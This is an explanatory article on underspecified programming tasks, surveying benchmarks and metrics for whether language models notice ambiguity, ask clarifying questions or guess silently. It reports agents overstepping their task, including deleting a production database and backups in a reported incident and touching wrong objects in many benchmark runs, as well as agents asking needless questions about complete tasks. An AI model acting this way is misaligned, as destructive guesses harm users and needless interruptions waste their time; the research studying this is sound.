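# Detecting underspecified programming tasks and rewarding calibrated uncertainty in model answers

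## What makes a programming task underspecified?

A programming task is underspecified when its description allows at least two programs that give different outputs on some input. For example, a task might ask for a function that should "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of integers and keep the remaining numbers in their original order. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], one programmer deletes every number that appears more than once and returns [1, 3, 5]. Another keeps the first copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Both programs fit the description. The person who set the task probably had one result in mind, but a reader cannot tell which from the wording.

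Programmers usually resolve such gaps by talking to whoever wants the program. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text and code in reply to a written request, make it easy to skip that conversation. A model can turn the request into working code within seconds, and many models pick one reading and present the result as if no other reading were possible. This raises the questions of whether a model, or a method built around it, can detect that a description leaves a choice open, and whether the certainty a model expresses matches the evidence it had. Answering either question requires a usable definition of "leaving a choice open."

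### A definition by outputs

The duplicates task comes from Orchid, a collection of deliberately ambiguous programming tasks that Yang, Hu and colleagues introduced in *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026). Their definition runs as follows. Write $R$ for the description, $\mathbb{I}(R)$ for the set of its plausible readings, and $F_I(x)$ for the correct output on input $x$ under reading $I$. Then $R$ is ambiguous for code when

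$$\exists\, I, I' \in \mathbb{I}(R)\ \text{ and an input } x \ \text{ such that }\ F_I(x) \neq F_{I'}(x).$$

A task is underspecified if two readings of it give different outputs on even one input. The two readings of the duplicates task give the same output on [1, 2, 3], so a programmer who tried only lists without repeats would never notice the problem. The definition also ignores harmless differences, such as variable names and internal methods, as long as the programs' outputs match.

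Almost any sentence has some perverse reading, so people have to judge which readings are plausible, meaning that a competent programmer might really adopt them. Counting how many implementers disagree is an unsafe substitute for this judgment, because implementers may agree out of shared habit. Ten programmers might all keep the first copy of each number even though the description is ambiguous. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) calls a decision determined when all conforming implementations resolve it the same way, and treats agreement among actual implementers as only an estimate of that. On its own corpus, the implementers agreed on every decision that the specification fixed, even when they worked without the specification.

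### Ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory descriptions

*ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) starts from the user's intent instead of from readings. Let $H$ be the set of all programs that satisfy the stated requirements and $H^*$ the set of programs that do what the user wants. A description is ambiguous when $H$ contains programs outside $H^*$. The paper's example is a function that should return a list "with elements incremented by a number", where the number is not specified. A description is incomplete when adding a specific missing requirement would shrink $H$ to $H^*$, so every incomplete description is also ambiguous. A description is contradictory when $H$ is empty, as when it says to add 1 to each element but the sample output for [1, 2, 3] is [3, 4, 5].

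The two definitions mostly pick out the same tasks, but they differ in some cases. Wu and colleagues count a missing limit on running time as incompleteness, although a slow program and a fast one may return identical outputs. If a user would be happy with either list of numbers, the task is ambiguous by the output definition but well specified by the definition from intent. No program can satisfy a contradictory description, so in practice a programmer has to ignore one of the conflicting statements and is again left choosing whether to add 1 or add 2.

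In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) damaged one task in all three ways. The original task was to compute the volume of a triangular prism, which the model did correctly. When they dropped the word "triangular", the model wrote a function that takes the base area as an input. When they asked for both code output and a textual formula, the model returned both. When they replaced the prism with a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", the model computed the area of a triangle and ignored the stretching.

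*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) makes the same distinction for network protocols. It calls a step a "gap" when no rule covers the situation and a "fork" when the rules permit two or more next states. A gap soon becomes a fork for whoever writes the program, because the program has to do something in that situation.

Linguistic types classify tasks by which part of the sentence makes them underspecified, so they overlap with the categories above. Yang and colleagues use four types. Three of the table's examples come from Orchid, and the film request comes from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025).

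| Type | Source of the ambiguity | Example | Two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | One word has several meanings | Keep the strings that contain a given "pattern" | With the pattern `c.t`, keep only strings containing exactly those characters, or treat the dot as a wildcard and keep "cat" too |
| Syntactic | The grammar permits several structures | Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget | The budget applies to both genres, or only to thrillers |
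| Semantic | A whole phrase has several meanings | Remove duplicate occurrences | Delete every repeated number, or keep its first copy |
| Vagueness | A necessary detail is missing | Shift the digits of a number "in a direction" | Shifting 1234 by one place gives 4123 or 2341 |

These labels are conventions, and other authors classify the problems differently. Nair and Anish (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, describe an older scheme from requirements engineering, the study of how people state what software should do. That scheme treats vagueness as closely related to ambiguity, and its fourth type, "pragmatic", covers sentences whose meaning depends on context. For example, "real-time" server statistics may mean updates every minute to a system administrator, within milliseconds to an engineer and once a day to a manager. Yang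 and colleagues leave this type out because it seldom arises in single functions. It is common in larger software, so results on small functions cover only part of the problem.

### Which open points matter

The duplicates task also leaves open what should happen if the list contains a word, and whether the function should alter the original list or build a new one. A description that settled every such point would be about as long as the program. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, regard being able to leave things out as the great strength of natural language, and distinguish two kinds of underspecification. In "indifferent" underspecification, the speaker accepts any outcome, as with "use any reasonable color scheme". In "pragmatic" underspecification, the speaker has preferences and relies on the listener to infer them, so a wrong inference is a failure. Delegation belongs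 to the pragmatic kind, because a manager who tells an engineer to handle the deployment has named no preferences but would still reject some results. Preferences that users discover only when they see the result are also pragmatic, but they are hard to fit into any definition based on what the user intended, because the user had not yet formed them when writing the task.

An open point therefore matters when it changes behaviour that the user cares about. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which concerns plans for research projects, annotators ask whether two competent implementers could follow the text and build materially different versions of the core method, with no evidence as to which version the author meant. Random seeds, file paths and logging frequency generally do not count. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests candidate questions by running code. For each question, a model writes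 three programs under each of two plausible answers, and all six are run on at least seven shared inputs. The question is kept only if the majority outputs under the two answers differ on at least one input. This procedure can show that behaviour changes, but the user still has to decide whether the change matters.

Leaving information out of a programming task can make a model much less likely to solve it. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) removed selected kinds of information from bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that human annotators had judged clear enough to solve. A coding agent, meaning a model that can edit files and run commands, solved 43.8% of the tasks with full reports and 23.7% of those with trimmed reports. Because the cuts were deliberate, the drop shows the effect missing information can have but gives little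 evidence of how often ordinary reports lack it.

Models also fill many gaps correctly. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, leaving some out of the instructions. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, roughly what we would expect if models have learned conventions better than special cases. Adding more requirements to the instructions could lower performance by 19%. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examines 47 programming problems on which looser wording consistently helped. In one, a stated numerical limit had led the model to use a formula for star-shaped graphs when the problem needed a search.

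### Four ways to respond

Faced with an open point, a model can ask, name its assumption, give a conditional answer, or commit silently to one reading.

Asking the user is the surest way to find out which program they want, provided they know the answer. Users cannot answer some questions, such as one about the internal state of a cache. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), by Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, agents worked on shortened bug reports and could question a simulated user who had the full text. This improved their results by up to 74% over working alone, though the agents did not ask unless the researchers prompted them to. Asking can also interrupt users unnecessarily. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested an agent on engineering briefs. Allowing the agent to ask questions corrected all six remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs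 that were already complete. In real use, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), when its coding agent Claude Code stopped itself, it did so 13% of the time to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 35% of the time to offer a choice of approaches. Anthropic adds that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments.

A model can state its assumption in one sentence, such as "I kept the first copy of each number." The user gets a program immediately and can object. If the assumption is wrong, the user needs a second attempt, and the sentence helps only users who read it. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, combines stating assumptions with asking questions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists its guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate."

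A conditional answer gives a separate program for each interpretation of the task. Saparina and Lapata train a model to answer this way and to state the interpretation behind each answer, which avoids an extra round of conversation. Their ambiguous examples have slightly more than two valid answers on average, and they expect at most five. When there are more, they suggest that a clarifying question may work better. This makes sense because three independent yes-or-no ambiguities already produce eight programs, which the user has to read and choose between.

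Silent commitment is the quickest response when the guess is right. When it is wrong, the user may not find out for some time, and Fang and colleagues point out that later work then builds on the mistake and makes it harder to correct. Repeating the request may not reveal the guess either. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, gave the model DeepSeek-V3 a task about deleting "repeating" connections in a network, which has the same ambiguity as the duplicates problem. A worked example in the description supported deleting every connection that appeared more than once, but all 20 programs they sampled kept the first copy. Some mistakes can't be corrected at all. OpenAI (2025) gives the case of an assistant that responds to "clean up my desktop" by deleting all the files.

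A model can decide roughly whether to ask a question or guess silently by comparing the expected effort of each. If $p$ is the probability that the guess is wrong, $r$ the effort of repairing it and $q$ the effort of a question that would settle the matter, asking is better when $p \cdot r > q$. With a one-minute question and a one-hour repair, asking is better when the chance of error exceeds one in sixty. The rule depends on the model's estimate of $p$, so the model needs to judge its own certainty as well as detect ambiguity.

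### How researchers keep score

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a test suite for each. Hidden tests, which are input-output checks that the model does not see, usually stand in for the intended program. If the tests accept only [1, 3, 5], a program that keeps the first copy of each repeated value fails just as a buggy program would, and we can't tell the two apart from the score alone.

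The usual score is pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes every test. If a model writes $n$ programs and $c$ of them pass, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of five generated programs pass, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@3, the chance that at least one of three programs drawn from the five passes, is 0.9. On an underspecified task, a high pass@3 may mean only that the model guessed at several interpretations of the task.

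Tests cannot grade an explanation or a clarifying question, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's answer or reasoning. Yang, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade how well models recognised the ambiguities in Orchid. Judges' grades need to be checked against human ratings. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, the judges agreed with human raters 95.6% of the time on whether an output met a given requirement, which is a fairly concrete question.

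A detector's precision is the share of the tasks it flags that really are ambiguous, and its recall is the share of ambiguous tasks that it flags. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, but its precision is only 50% if half the tasks are ambiguous. The same measures apply to the questions a model asks. When Fang and colleagues simply prompted GPT-5.5 to ask questions or write code, 59% of its questions matched one labeled necessary in the benchmark, but they covered only 15% of the necessary questions.

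Some methods give a score instead of a yes or no. These scores can be evaluated with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would not change it. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

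## Can language models recognise an ambiguous specification?

Researchers have tested this in two ways. One is to ask a model whether a task description is clear, and models tend to call clear tasks ambiguous too. The other is to give the model the task and see whether it asks any questions before it starts writing code. In these tests, models mostly ask too few.

### Asking the model directly

Larbi and colleagues tested this directly by asking seven models to label programming task descriptions as clear or unclear. The test set was balanced, with 300 original descriptions from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems, and 300 defective versions written by GPT-4, of which 100 were ambiguous, 100 incomplete and 100 contradictory. Five researchers reviewed the defective versions and judged that 93% contained the intended defect. The team edited the rest by hand so that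 they did too.

The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines both kinds of mistake in one number:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $FN$ count the unclear descriptions that the model called unclear and clear, respectively, and $TN$ and $FP$ count the clear descriptions that it called clear and unclear. The coefficient ranges from −1 for a classifier that is always wrong to 1 for a perfect one, and guessing gives a value near 0. A model that calls every description unclear has perfect recall, but its coefficient is set to 0 by convention. When the two groups are the same size and the model has the same error rate on both, the coefficient equals twice the accuracy minus one.

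The seven models scored between −0.06 and 0.47 on HumanEval and between −0.10 and 0.45 on MBPP. If the errors were evenly spread, a score of 0.47 would correspond to about 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4 and the two Qwen2.5 models did best. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote the damaged descriptions, and a model might recognise wording it tends to produce. When the models also had to name the type of defect, most did best on contradictions and worst on ambiguity. We would expect this because a contradictory description contains both conflicting statements, whereas a reader has to think of the second meaning of an ambiguous sentence.

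The same models still wrote code from the damaged descriptions, and users would have had little warning that anything was wrong. On HumanEval, GPT-4 solved 73.8% of the original tasks and 34.8% of the ambiguous ones. Yet 99% of its programs for the ambiguous tasks ran without an error, so nearly two thirds ran but did the wrong thing.

Yang and colleagues used Orchid to put the direct question to models on a larger scale. They took 1,304 tasks from HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench, a larger collection of function-writing tasks, and had DeepSeek-V3 write four ambiguous versions of each, one for each linguistic type of ambiguity. People checked 1,312 of the 5,216 variants individually, which took over 246 hours, but did not check the other 3,904 this way. Ambiguity lowered pass@1 by 7.2 percentage points on average. GPT-4 lost between 27 and 32 points on the BigCodeBench tasks with every type of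 ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10, so something besides ambiguity may have affected GPT-4's answers there.

The recognition test used a fixed prompt to ask five models whether each description was ambiguous and, if so, why. GPT-4 compared each reply with a reference note on the inserted ambiguity and assigned it to exactly one of four levels. A model could be unaware of any ambiguity, detect one without finding its source, localise the ambiguous phrase, or "tackle" the ambiguity by giving plausible interpretations or options. Replies that tackled an ambiguity were therefore not also counted as localising it. The researchers checked 50 of GPT-4's gradings by hand and agreed with 96% of them.

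The table gives the results for lexical ambiguity in the HumanEval tasks. The last column is the sum of localisation and tackling, and the calculation for the second-to-last column is explained below.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Clear tasks flagged (calculated) | Found the inserted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 97.0% | 50.8% | 94% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 87.8% | 51.8% | 82% | 59.2% |
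| GPT-4 | 78.7% | 55.2% | 64% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.0% | 55.4% | 63% | 56.7% |
| CodeLlama | 39.0% | 57.1% | 29% | 20.1% |

### What a precision of 50% means

Claude 3.5's recall of 97% is less impressive given how it treated the clear tasks. Every ambiguous description in this test has a clear original, so half of all the descriptions are ambiguous. Any detector that ignores the text, whether it flags everything or flips a coin, would therefore have a precision of 50%.

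The share of clear tasks that a model flagged follows from the two published numbers. Let $R$ be the recall, $P$ the precision and $F$ the share of clear tasks flagged. Because the groups are equally large,

$$P = \frac{R}{R+F}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F = \frac{R\,(1-P)}{P} = \frac{0.970 \times 0.492}{0.508} \approx 0.94.$$

Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the ambiguous tasks and about 94% of the clear ones. Calculating $F$ from each of the other three types of ambiguity also gives about 94%, as it should, because all four types share the same original tasks. The Matthews correlation coefficient for this result is 0.07. The highest in the study is 0.30, for DeepSeek-V3 on HumanEval tasks with missing details. Larbi and colleagues' scores may be higher partly because their test includes contradictions, which were easier for most models to detect.

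Precision depends on how common ambiguous tasks are, so it would usually be lower still in ordinary use. If one task in ten were ambiguous, Claude 3.5's precision would be about 10%, and a developer would learn almost nothing from its warning.

Pointing to the inserted ambiguity is a more demanding test, and the results are better than the precision suggests. Claude 3.5 found the ambiguous word in 66% of the HumanEval tasks. On the BigCodeBench tasks that people had checked, its recall was 97.6%, but it found the ambiguous word in only 27.5%, so it usually called a description ambiguous without finding the cause. Larbi and colleagues also asked models to explain what was wrong. They report that almost all the explanations were unclear or irrelevant, but give no count.

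### Are the clear tasks clear?

All of this assumes that the original specifications are clear, but there is some reason to doubt that. Yang and colleagues removed input-output examples and code snippets from them before use, and examples often resolve an ambiguity. For instance, showing that [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5] should become [1, 3, 5] makes it clear that "remove the duplicates" means dropping every repeated value entirely, not keeping one copy of each. A model that flags an original as ambiguous may therefore be right if its examples have been removed.

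The programs that models wrote for the original tasks also disagreed. Yang and colleagues compared programs in pairs and counted a conflict whenever the two differed on at least one test. Across models, 30.6% of pairs conflicted on the HumanEval originals and 51.0% on the checked BigCodeBench originals. Ambiguity raised these figures only to 36.5% and 57.3%. Bugs also cause conflicts, and the models failed more than half of the BigCodeBench originals, so the figures do not show that half of those tasks are ambiguous. They do show that the comparison assumes the originals are clear. Larbi and colleagues' test makes the same assumption, because the reviewers examined only the damaged descriptions.

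If some of the original tasks are in fact ambiguous, the published precision understates the models' performance, but correcting for this would not make Claude 3.5 a useful detector. Even if half of the HumanEval originals were ambiguous and Claude 3.5 correctly flagged all of them, it would still have had to flag 88% of the clear half to reach 94% overall. On BigCodeBench it flagged about 99% of the originals, so it barely separates clear tasks from ambiguous ones, however the originals are labelled.

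A more serious limit is that the models tested are old. The models that labelled Orchid date from March 2023 to December 2024, and Larbi and colleagues used models of the same generation, so we can't infer from these numbers how a 2026 model would respond to the same prompt. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from tests in which a model has to ask a question of its own.

### Agents that are free to ask

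Ambig-SWE, by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, tests agents on the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified in three settings. In the full setting, the agent gets the original report. In the hidden setting, it gets a version that GPT-4o has shortened, and it cannot ask anyone questions. In the interactive setting, it gets the shortened version and must question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, who has the full report and answers only from it. With this interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its full-setting performance, and Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%.

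These figures show how much questions help once an agent asks them. To test whether agents notice when they should ask, the researchers gave each agent either the full or the shortened report and let it decide. They also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. A neutral prompt mentioned that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one said that asking was critical to success. A good agent would ask about the shortened reports but not the full ones.

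| Model | Neutral prompt: asked about full / shortened reports | Strong prompt: asked about full / shortened reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 56% | 3% / 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 19% | 36% / 90% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 3% | 6% / 34% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% / 69% | 4% / 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 43% | 93% / 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek-V2 about almost nothing, but it made all three Claude models better at telling underspecified reports from complete ones. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 89% accuracy under the strong prompt. Sonnet 3.5 reached 84% under the medium prompt, which told it to check that it had all the information before going on.

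The task was easier than it would be in practice. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened reports with naturally underspecified ones and found that the natural ones contain more code snippets, error messages and references to specific files. An agent could therefore recognise many of the shortened reports by their lack of such details, without working out what was missing. However, the researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code for a while before asking would count as having missed the problem. They add, though, that agents that do not engage early rarely do so later.

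### Counting the right questions

A model can ask a question without asking about the point the specification leaves open. HumanEvalComm, by Wu and Fard (2025), was an early attempt to test the questions models ask about code. It introduced ambiguity, inconsistency and incompleteness into HumanEval problems, then scored whether models asked good questions and went on to write correct programs. But it does not record which ambiguity each problem contains, so it cannot show which ambiguities models find or miss.

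*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) records what is missing from each task. Two doctoral students took problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems, and deleted one to three pieces of information from each. For every deletion, they wrote down the question that would recover the information and its answer. The resulting 419 tasks need 1.65 questions on average. The model is prompted to either ask exactly one question or return the code. If its question matches one on the list, it gets the answer. Otherwise it is told that nothing is unclear on that point. GPT-4o does the matching, and its decisions agreed closely with human ones (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.89).

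The main score, the turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR), gives more credit to a needed question the earlier it comes. If $h_i$ is 1 when the $i$-th of $n$ questions hits a new item on the list and 0 otherwise, and the list has $K$ items, then

$$\text{TKQR} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \bigg/ \sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

If a task has two needed questions and a model asks three questions, with the needed ones second and third, the numerator is 0.63 + 0.50, the denominator is 1 + 0.63, and the score is 0.69. The denominator includes only as many terms as the model asked questions, so a model that asks one needed question and stops scores 1, even if two more were needed. The score therefore has to be read together with the number of questions asked.

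| Model | Questions per task (1.65 needed) | TKQR | Pass@1, ambiguous / full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 29.8% / 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 39.1% / 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 27.2% / 35.0% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.70 | 0.21 | 41.1% / 52.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 27.7% / 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 38.2% / 48.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 asked nearly the right number of questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash asked too many, but neither asked the right ones often. When a task had two gaps, the most successful model found both in only 8% of cases. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before answering, it asked slightly fewer questions (0.24 per task) and passed 34.3% of the ambiguous tasks, down from 38.2% without reasoning. Models may use the reasoning to work out a plausible interpretation instead of asking, but the experiment does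 not test this.

The models were best at spotting missing units and rounding rules. They were much worse at spotting missing rules for comparing items or breaking ties, where none found more than 12.5% of the gaps. Three models scored exactly 66.7% on units and 100% on rounding, which suggests that these categories contain very few cases. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) finds similarly uneven results for coding agents working on software issues. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode covered the purpose and scope of an issue most reliably, but Codex covered only about 42% of the expected information on code structure and on the meaning of data.

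Some of the low scores may be due to flaws in the benchmark. *ClarifyCodeBench* examines three failures in detail, and in two of them the text left after the annotators' deletion still determines the answer. One problem starts with a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0, and allows at most 100 operations. The annotators deleted the sentence promising that the stack never runs empty, and the model wrote a program that starts with an empty stack. But the stack cannot run out before the 100th operation, so the deleted sentence added nothing. The model had misread the first line. In the other case, the annotators deleted an example from a problem that asks for the "shortest palindrome" beginning with a given string, and the model returned a longer one. Neither task is underspecified, so a model did nothing wrong by not asking a question about them. We cannot estimate from two cases how many of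 the 419 tasks are like this.

In their experiments with the question-selecting method CONTRA, Fang and colleagues also tested four newer models with a plain prompt and low reasoning effort, this time on the 419 tasks and 80 fully specified ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 31.8% of the needed questions, Grok 4.5 asked 16.0% and GPT-5-mini asked 14.3%, close to the 15% already mentioned for GPT-5.5. Only 21% of the questions GPT-5-mini asked were needed, compared with 59% for GPT-5.5. These percentages are shares of questions, so they are not comparable with Orchid's 50%, which is a share of descriptions.

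### When agents act on a guess

A wrong guess in a short function makes a test fail, but agents that run commands on live systems can do more damage. In a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, an agent working on a task for the test environment reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench to study this kind of failure. The benchmark has 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the work of deploying and maintaining software, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. Each family has 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels) and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems (two levels). The system and the correct action stay the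 same within each family.

Five agents, each a model paired with the software that runs it, worked with human confirmation switched off. A program compared the system before and after each run to see what had changed. The agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. When they acted, they touched the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, which is 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

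Vague targets caused most of the drop in correctness. When the target was uniquely named, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest wording ("the old one"). Some of that drop is unavoidable, because several objects fit the vaguest wording and only one counts as correct. How often agents acted is more informative. Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 acted in 65.3% of runs when the target was clear and 36.4% when it was vaguest, a change in the right direction. DeepSeek-V4 hardly changed, acting in 82.9% and 81.3% of runs. The possible damage made almost no difference to any of the agents. Pooled over all five, they acted in 65.5% of cases where the damage would be contained and 64.0% of cases where it would be far-reaching.

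Even when the prompt named a unique target, agents chose a wrong object in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted, so vague targets don't explain every overstep in these results. Four of the five combinations used a small model, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Codex-5.1-mini, and a stronger model might do better.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on long tasks. They deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, then ran agents on the resulting variants to see whether the deletion mattered. They classed a variant as outcome-critical if the agents always failed, divergent if results varied, and benign if the agents reliably filled the gap. The final set has 285 variants. The agents could use a tool to ask a simulated user questions, and the table shows the share of runs in which they did.

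| Model | MCP-Atlas (using online tools) | TheAgentCompany (office work) | SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Apart from GPT-5.2, the models rarely asked about code. The code-repair set contains 35 benign variants out of 100, so an agent that asked only where the gap mattered would do so in at most about 65% of runs. GPT-5.2 asked more often than that, and its questions raised the share of tasks it solved in at least one of three tries from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% with or without the tool for asking questions. Not asking therefore hurt its results less than its asking rate alone would suggest, though it still left tasks unsolved that GPT-5.2 could solve by asking.

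How often models ask also depends heavily on the set-up. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which uses variants from LHAW, reports that on TheAgentCompany tasks GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These rates are all well below the table's figures. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, by which time an agent may have done a good deal based on a guess.

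### The gap between recognising and asking

In Ambig-SWE, Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question when asking was optional. When the prompt required questions, it asked about six per task and got more new information from the answers than any other model tested. Since it could ask useful questions, something else must explain why it asked none when they were optional.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) turned 750 problems into 2,250 ambiguous tasks by removing the goal, removing technical conditions or replacing a precise term with a vague one. It instructed eleven coding agents to clarify before coding. In their first reply, the agents raised between 77% and 87% of the key points about what the user wanted, and between 54% and 66% of the missing technical conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised 85% of the key points, but asked only 0.29 questions per task in *ClarifyCodeBench*. Besides the instruction,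 the benchmarks differ in how noticeable the gaps are, since a missing goal is harder to overlook than a missing detail. *ClarEval* also has no clear tasks, so these measures would not penalise an agent that questioned every user at length.

The strongest recent models do well when they are told to ask clarifying questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 real commissions from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent first questions a simulated client and then has to build the software without further help. A separate copy of the agent, given the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wants. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on these questions and delivered working software for 67% of the commissions. Because the instructions require the agent to clarify important details, the results show how well it can find out what is missing,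 but not whether it would try to without being told.

Encouragement alone changes how often a model asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer, or that the user was busy and should hear only about essentials. It asked 266 questions in 300 runs for the waiting user and 124 for the busy one, and the questions raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 and 16.7 percentage points respectively. The surrounding software also affects how often a model asks. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex and in 10.5% inside OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking a more visible option.

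The CONTRA experiments give the cleanest comparison because only the procedure changes, not the models or tasks. With the plain prompt, the four models asked 19% of the needed questions on average. CONTRA instead has the model list possible questions over several rounds. Within about four rounds, the lists contained most of the needed questions, but also many that were not needed. The task description already answered some of these, and when Fang and colleagues removed the check for such questions, the precision of GPT-5-mini's questions fell from 36% to 26%. Even after all the checks, including one that runs programs written under each possible answer, the lists covered 50% of the needed questions at a precision of only 22%. A final step, which picks at most five questions and takes the user's earlier answers into account, raised precision to 45% but lowered coverage to 38%. That is twice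 the coverage of the plain prompt, but the model still has to guess how to fill more than half of the gaps.

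## Does disagreement between sampled programs reveal ambiguity?

We can test whether a description is ambiguous by having a model write the program several times and checking whether the programs behave alike, instead of asking the model directly. Models choose their output partly at random, so one request can produce different code each time. If some programs return [1, 3, 5] for the duplicates task and others return [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the description probably didn't specify which to return. This test can miss ambiguity if the model makes the same guess every time, and it can falsely suggest ambiguity if the programs differ because some of them contain bugs.

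### Behavioural clustering, step by step

Researchers call the procedure behavioural or semantic clustering. It has four steps:

1. Sample $k$ programs from the same description.
2. Collect a set of test inputs.
3. Run every program on every input.
4. Group the programs whose outputs match on all the inputs, and flag the task as ambiguous if there is more than one group.

The result depends heavily on the inputs, since lists without repeats do not separate the two readings of the duplicates task. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) has a model write a few seed inputs, then alters them automatically according to their type, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The second change would turn [1, 2, 3] into [1, 2, 2, 3], which does separate the two readings.

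Test cases that a model writes without such alterations often don't test the decision a task leaves open. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) built 40 tasks that each leave one decision open and had three models write 600 test suites for them. In 42.7% of the suites, no test could distinguish the two readings of the task.

Some methods also measure how the programs are spread over the groups. If $p_i$ is the share of programs in group $i$, the semantic entropy is

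$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy is 0 when all programs behave alike and grows as their behavior varies more. Jia and colleagues give the example of the task "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". DeepSeek-V3 carried out both operations in sequence in 10% of its programs and swapped the case of the consonants only in the other 90%. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even split. Mu and colleagues' rule flags any task with entropy above zero, even if only one program out of 20 behaves differently.

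### Turning the differences into questions or a new description

In Mu and colleagues' system, ClarifyGPT, the model receives one program from each group, works out how they differ, and writes questions about the differences. The system adds the user's answers to the description, and the model then writes the final program. If there is only one group, the system returns one of its programs without asking anything.

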